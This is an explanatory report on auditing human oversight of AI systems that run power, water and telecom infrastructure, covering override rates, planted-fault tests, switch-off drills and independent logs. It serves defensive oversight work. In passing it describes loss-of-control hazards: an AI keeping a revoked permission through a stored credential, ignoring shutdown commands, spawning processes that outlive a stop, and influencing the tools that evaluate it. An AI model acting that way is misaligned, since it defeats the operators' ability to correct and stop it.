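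| CISA's guidance | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only |
| NERC's standards | Certified staff hold the posts | Certified staff have the authority | Annual test of backup control, possibly with the same software |
| California's reports | The software, in test cars | Counts of takeovers, without response times | The test driver, if there is one |

No public record appears to show what share of an AI system's actions go unreviewed, or how often people override them, for any power grid, water system, telecom network or port. TM Forum's validations of telecom networks leave out both figures. Regulators also don't seem to publish how long staff take to notice and correct an AI system's mistakes, or the results of drills in which staff work without it.

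Operators could work out some of this easily. A control system that logs its commands can usually also log whether a person approved, changed or reversed each one, so some companies may already have the data for an override rate they have never calculated. Drills are harder because they take staff away from other work and carry some risk.

The least visible fact may be the number of employees who could still do the job by hand. Colonial Pipeline's chief executive discussed the loss of such employees with senators only after the 2021 shutdown. New York's utilities are due to report again in about May 2027, and the commission could ask them for that number.

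## How to audit the degree of human override

An outside auditor with access to a control room could collect most of the evidence that public records lack. The audit would have five steps:

1. Map which people and systems can command what.
2. Use the logs to measure the unreviewed action share.
3. Plant faults and count how many the staff catch.
4. Switch the AI off in a drill and time the return to stable manual operation.
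5. Check that the override and the logs don't depend on the AI system.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking oversight. An auditor using a checklist confirms, for example, that a stop button exists and that staff have been trained. In an empirical test, staff supervise a system that makes mistakes, and the auditor measures what they do. A checklist is cheap, but a company can complete it without having effective oversight. Tests cost more and need expertise, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. The paper suggests adding a test where a checklist gives no clear answer. That will often be the case for infrastructure, because a checklist can't establish whether a crew can still run a plant by hand.

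### The hazards behind the checks

The five steps draw on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe control actions that engineers in safety-critical industries have used for decades. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. Analysts decide which losses to prevent and identify the system states that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. Then they ask how and why each command might become unsafe.

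A command can be unsafe in four ways. Suppose an operator can switch a town's water pumps from AI to manual control. She might fail to switch while the AI is draining the tank, switch when the AI is working well and no crew is ready, switch too late, or hand control back before anyone has fixed the fault. The override could fail even if the alarm, the operator and the switch all work as designed, because the approval procedure could take longer than the tank takes to empty.

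*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a coding agent inside a typical AI company. Six of the eight hazards it lists correspond closely to the steps of an infrastructure audit.

| Step | Hazard in the STPA analysis | Established practice | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map commands | The AI has more permissions than its task requires | Reviewing which staff have access | Treating the AI and its vendor as holders of authority |
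| Measure unreviewed actions | The AI acts faster than people can detect and intervene | Logging commands | Calculating and reporting the share |
| Plant faults | People use AI output without effective independent checks | Simulator tests for reactor operators | Planted faults in everyday supervision of AI |
| Switch the AI off | Dependencies prevent safe rollback or shutdown | Annual tests of backup grid control centers | Timed operation without the AI |
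| Check independence | Only automation filters what people see, or the AI influences the tools that evaluate it | Independent interlocks | Testing overrides and logs with the AI disconnected |

This analysis is a good reason to look for these hazards but not evidence that they are common. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about AI companies, didn't study infrastructure, and say they have not confirmed that the hazards occur in practice. They also note that other analysts might draw the diagram differently and find different hazards.

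Some official standards cover parts of the audit. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 ISO document on transferring control from AI to people and verifying that a system is controllable, and another on surrounding AI with safety functions that don't use AI. But *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, finds that while organizations have widely specified oversight mechanisms, most independent evaluations have used simulated conditions.

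### Who can command what

For each command that reaches the equipment, the auditor lists who can issue it, who can block or reverse it, and who can change the limits on it. At a water utility, the commands would include changing a pump's speed, lowering the tank level that sets off an alarm, switching to manual control, and updating the software. The auditor might find that the vendor can lower the alarm level remotely and that nobody on the night shift knew this.

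The auditor then compares the AI's permissions with its tasks. A controller that sets pump speeds, for example, has no need to change alarm levels. The auditor should try the forbidden commands from the AI's own account on a test copy of the system, because the AI's actual access can differ from the company's policy. In one scenario that Carlucci and colleagues describe, staff withdraw a permission, but the AI keeps it through a stored credential from before the change.

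The map should also show who has the authority to reduce the AI's role. When the same researchers examined what AI companies publish about their safeguards, they found a named role that could allow an AI system's temporary use before a full audit, but none that could pause or restrict it. The companies may have such a role internally. A utility could easily have the same gap, because managers need a procedure to install an AI system but may not think about removing it until something goes wrong.

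A map goes out of date when the software changes, so the auditor should repeat this step after every major update. If the update changes how the AI behaves, the auditor should repeat the later tests too.

### Counting unreviewed actions

The unreviewed action share is easy to calculate if the logs are complete, but a single figure for a whole company would mean little. Suppose an AI dispatcher makes 9,990 small battery adjustments a day without review, and connects or disconnects ten power lines. The share is 99.9% if a person approves all ten line commands and 100% if nobody approves any of them. The auditor should calculate the share separately for each kind of action, starting with those that could do serious harm quickly.

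The auditor also has to decide what counts as a review. Coding agents provide unusually good data on this. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the company's coding agent's requests to run a command or take a similar step, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is partly justified, but people seem to examine a whole plan more critically than one of many small steps. A utility might get better oversight from one careful review of the day's switching plan than from 200 separate approvals.

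Many of these users had also written standing rules that approve commands in advance, some of them broad enough to allow almost anything. An action approved by a standing rule should count as unreviewed, even if it appears in the log as "approved".

An auditor can calculate whether operators had time to consider the actions they approved. An operator who approves 400 actions in an eight-hour shift has at most 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can properly check at most 96 actions in that shift. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting*, a 2026 paper on hidden weaknesses in AI safety, calls arrangements that only look like control "fictional human oversight" and recommends a minimum amount of review for safety-critical decisions.

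Even an accurate figure for human review has to be compared with how much review the system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work but only 29.6% of the second's. Reviewing 35% would have been too little for the first system and more than enough for the second.

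The unreviewed share can also rise while people intervene more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users let the coding agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did this more often. They also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. They had moved from in the loop to on the loop, and the unreviewed share alone would have understated their involvement.

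### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how often people notice, so it is a less direct measure of control than it seems. Two hypothetical plants illustrate the problem.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| AI actions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong actions | 100 | 20 |
| Overrides | 120 | 20 |
| Wrong actions that staff caught | 60 | 18 |
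| Correct actions that staff overrode | 60 | 2 |
| Wrong actions that staff missed | 40 | 2 |
| **Override rate** | **1.2%** | **0.2%** |
| **Share of wrong actions caught** | **60%** | **90%** |

Plant A's override rate is six times plant B's, but plant B has better oversight. Plant B's staff catch a larger share of the AI's mistakes and rarely override its correct decisions. Half of plant A's overrides replaced a correct action, which could do harm.

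Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If plant A's override rate fell to 0.2% next year, the software might have improved, or the staff might have stopped checking. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes a similar point about correction rates and recommends combining them with reviews of individual cases, including the reasons for each rejection and the time people spent on it.

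Real logs would record the 120 overrides but wouldn't identify the 40 mistakes that everyone missed. An auditor could look for them in a sample of the actions that staff let through, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for detecting rubber-stamping. But plant A's staff let through 9,880 actions, of which only 40 were wrong, so a random sample of 500 would contain about two mistakes, far too few to estimate how many mistakes staff miss.

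### Planting faults

If the auditor inserts the mistakes, she knows how many there are. Airport security services already do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices them.

The largest of the recent tests with AI agents involved software, not infrastructure. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

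People stopped only six commands that the automatic check would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make the automatic check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer at a power company. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

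*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that reveals more about why people miss faults. In it, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. They readily identified the problem when the code failed a visible check, but fixed silent faults in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An auditor therefore shouldn't accept a crew's own assessment of how well it supervises.

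Counting clicks wouldn't help much either, because participants typed and moved the cursor at similar rates whether or not they found the fault. Those who found it took longer, 10.8 minutes on average instead of 5.8, and spent a larger share of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. A company that improved its displays after a bad audit would therefore still need to repeat the test.

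The timing of a planted fault can change the result. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught half of the silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so its exact size means little. Still, an auditor should avoid testing a crew just after an incident, when everyone may be unusually alert, and should also test during the last hours of long shifts.

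The choice of fault matters even more. Participants fixed the silent fault in 75% of attempts at the easiest task and 8% at the hardest. A company that chose its own faults could get almost any score it wanted. The auditor should choose them instead, using past incidents and the hazard analysis, and include some of similar difficulty every year to keep results comparable.

To find out why a crew misses faults, the auditor can follow a procedure in *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) and run the test both with staff working as usual and with staff told to look for an error. If they catch 40% of the faults when working as usual and 90% when told to look, they have the skill but aren't using it, and a lighter workload might help. If they catch only 45% when told to look, they need training or better information.

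A reliable result requires a fair number of planted faults. If staff catch three-quarters of them, the margin of error is about 27 percentage points either way with 10 faults and about 11 with 60. An audit could reach 60 in a year by giving each of five crews one fault a month, which is probably rare enough that staff would still trust the system.

Planting errors to test staff is safest when people must approve the AI's actions, because the auditor can change the proposal on the screen and make sure the altered version never reaches the equipment. It is riskier when the AI acts by itself and staff only watch, because a fake reading could hide a real fault. In that case, the auditor can use a simulator or recorded data from an earlier shift. If the test has to be live, a second operator should watch the true readings.

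### Switching the AI off

The fourth step tests whether staff can run the plant without the AI, since they might catch every planted fault and still be unable to do so. The auditor has the AI switched off and times how long staff take to reach stable manual operation, which the auditor must define in advance. For a water utility, stable operation could mean two hours with every tank and pressure reading within its normal limits.

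If the company relies on conventional software as its fallback, it needs one drill to test whether that software can take over and another to test whether people could cope if the software also failed. For frequency control, the auditor should test only the automatic backup.

A switch-off drill doesn't measure how long staff take to notice a fault, because everyone knows the AI is off. The auditor has to add the time that staff took to notice planted faults to the drill time. If a slow crew takes 50 minutes to notice a fault and another 45 to restore stable operation, the total is 95 minutes, which is too slow for a plant where serious damage begins after 90. The drill would still look like a success because it records only the 45 minutes.

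Some drills should begin with low tanks and inaccurate displays, since crews might face these after a real failure but wouldn't in an orderly test. Crews also need practice in deciding to switch the AI off. Barrett and colleagues warn that people may recognize that an AI system needs to be taken offline but be unwilling to do it because a service depends on it. The auditor can test this by giving a shift supervisor signs of a fault and seeing whether she orders the AI switched off or calls a manager who doesn't answer.

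### What drills can prove

A run of successful drills is weaker evidence than it looks. If a crew has succeeded in n drills without a failure, the highest failure chance consistent with that record at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 30 successes without a failure, the auditor still can't rule out a failure rate of about 9.5% at 95% confidence, because a crew that failed that often would have a 5% chance of succeeding 30 times in a row.

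| Successful drills in a row | Failure chance could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

At one drill a month, 299 drills would take almost 25 years. By then the company would have replaced the AI, most of the equipment and many of the staff, so the early drills would no longer be relevant. Drills therefore can't establish that a crew will almost never fail, though a single failed drill may be enough to show that a crew is unprepared.

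The auditor can learn more by recording how long each drill takes as well as whether the crew passes. Suppose the crew has four hours before serious damage occurs. Thirty drills that all took less than 40 minutes are much more reassuring than 30 that took between three and a half and four hours, though the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 9.5% for both.

The formula also assumes that each drill has the same chance of failure, that one result doesn't affect another, and that drills resemble emergencies. The last assumption is the least plausible. Suppose crews fail 2% of drills that managers announce in advance for weekday mornings, but would fail 30% of real emergencies at night. The company would have about a 55% chance of passing 30 drills in a row, and the formula would then give a limit of 9.5%, less than a third of the true rate. Unannounced drills at random times would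 reduce this error, though they can't recreate the fear and confusion of a real emergency.

### Whether the override and the logs are independent

An AI system could pass all these tests and still be hard to stop if stopping it depends on the system itself. Carlucci and colleagues describe shutdown commands that work only if the target program responds to them, so a program that has stopped responding can keep running indefinitely. They also describe programs that start other programs, which keep running after someone stops the original.

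The direct test is to disconnect the AI's servers and network, then check what still works. Operators need their displays, alarms and telephones, and crews need to open the substation doors. The auditor should also confirm that the stop command works when the AI doesn't respond, and that no copy of the software is still sending commands. Facebook would probably have discovered some of its problems before its 2021 outage if it had tested disconnecting its backbone network.

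Rollback needs its own test because, even if a company has kept a copy of the old control software, that software might not recognize pumps or batteries installed since. Engineers can check by running the old software on a test system with the current equipment list.

The other steps rely on logs. If the AI writes the only record of what it did, a fault could corrupt both the action and the evidence. The auditor can compare a sample of log entries with readings from a separate instrument. If the log shows that a pump ran at half speed from 2 a.m. to 3 a.m., the flow meter's readings should match. A better arrangement is to store every command on a separate machine, where the AI cannot change it.

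Operators also need access to unfiltered readings. Automatic summaries are useful when a disturbance sets off a thousand alarms, but operators who can see only the summary can't notice what it leaves out. The auditor can plant an alarm, keep it out of the summary, and check whether operators can find it in the unfiltered readings.

### Cost, danger, staging and secrecy

The cost of an audit is mostly staff time. If each of 60 planted faults takes an engineer four hours to prepare, and four drills a year each need six extra people for eight hours, the total is 432 hours. At $100 an hour, that comes to about $43,000 a year, not counting any efficiency lost while the AI is off. This is a small expense for a national grid company, but it could be most of a salary at a small water utility. Small utilities could share auditors, simulators and a collection of planted faults. Regulators could require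 only a checklist when failure would do little damage and people would have plenty of time to respond.

Live drills can cause the accidents they are supposed to prevent. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster occurred during a safety test for which operators had disabled some of the reactor's protections. Infrastructure also has to run continuously and offers few opportunities for testing, as *SoK* notes.

A company should therefore begin the drill on a simulator. Next, the crew can plan by hand while the AI stays in control, so that an engineer can compare the crew's decisions with the AI's. After that, the crew can take over one pump or one district at a quiet time, but only with every interlock working and written conditions for ending the drill. Luo and colleagues switched cooling controllers daily, so live switching can be routine where the stakes are low. For a national grid's dispatch system,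 the drill may never safely go beyond a simulator and a few regions, and the audit report should state this limit.

Companies will be tempted to stage good results by announcing the date, choosing the best crew and rehearsing the fault, or to drop failures from the record. A company whose crews fail 13 of 43 drills could report 30 successes in a row by classifying the failures as canceled. To prevent this, the auditor should choose the shift and the fault at random, receive the logs directly, and publish the number of drills that began as well as the number that succeeded.

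Secrecy is a more reasonable concern. A list of faults that a power company's staff usually miss would help an attacker, and a vendor may not want competitors to see how its controller behaves. Carlucci and colleagues propose a two-tier system for AI companies, in which the public sees aggregated or redacted figures and a designated auditor sees everything under a duty of confidentiality. An infrastructure regulator could do the same by publishing the share of planted faults that staff caught, the longest recovery time and the date of the last drill, while keeping the faults themselves secret. The AI system shouldn't have access to the list either, especially if it is an agent that can search the company's files.

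### One score or several

Averaging audit results into a single score treats safeguards as if one could replace another. A regulator with results from dozens of utilities will still want such a score, because managers and the public can understand one number and a company can't easily draw attention away from it by advertising its best result. The following example uses two invented utilities to show what an average can hide.

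| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Weight | Utility C | Utility D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command map | 20% | 95 | 75 |
| Complete logs | 20% | 100 | 75 |
| Planted faults caught | 25% | 90 | 75 |
| Return to manual operation | 15% | 0 | 75 |
| Independent override and logs | 20% | 95 | 75 |
| **Weighted average** | | **80.5** | **75** |

Utility C has the higher score, but nobody there can run the system without the AI. Because the fallback has a weight of 15%, a utility without one loses at most 15 points. It could regain most of them by improving its paperwork, which is much cheaper than training a crew. Different weights would only make a different safeguard the easiest to neglect.

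These safeguards can hardly replace one another, because even perfect logs can't replace a crew that knows how to operate the pumps.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to keep the measures separate. It distinguishes taking over when an AI system fails, detecting its errors, and relying on it to the right degree, which means correcting its mistakes without overruling its good decisions. A crew can be good at one of these and bad at another. For instance, Plant A's staff might take over smoothly after an alarm, even though they miss 40% of the AI's mistakes and overrule it wrongly as often as rightly.

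Separate measures seem better than a single score, with a minimum for each safeguard the system needs. The minimum for human detection would be high at a water utility, where people have hours to act, and would not apply to frequency control. The measures should use natural units where possible, since "95 minutes to restore supply" is easier to compare with the time before harm occurs than "62 points" is.

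Regulators who still need to summarize each utility in a single result could publish its weakest result instead of its average. For utility C, they would report that its staff had never run the system without the AI.
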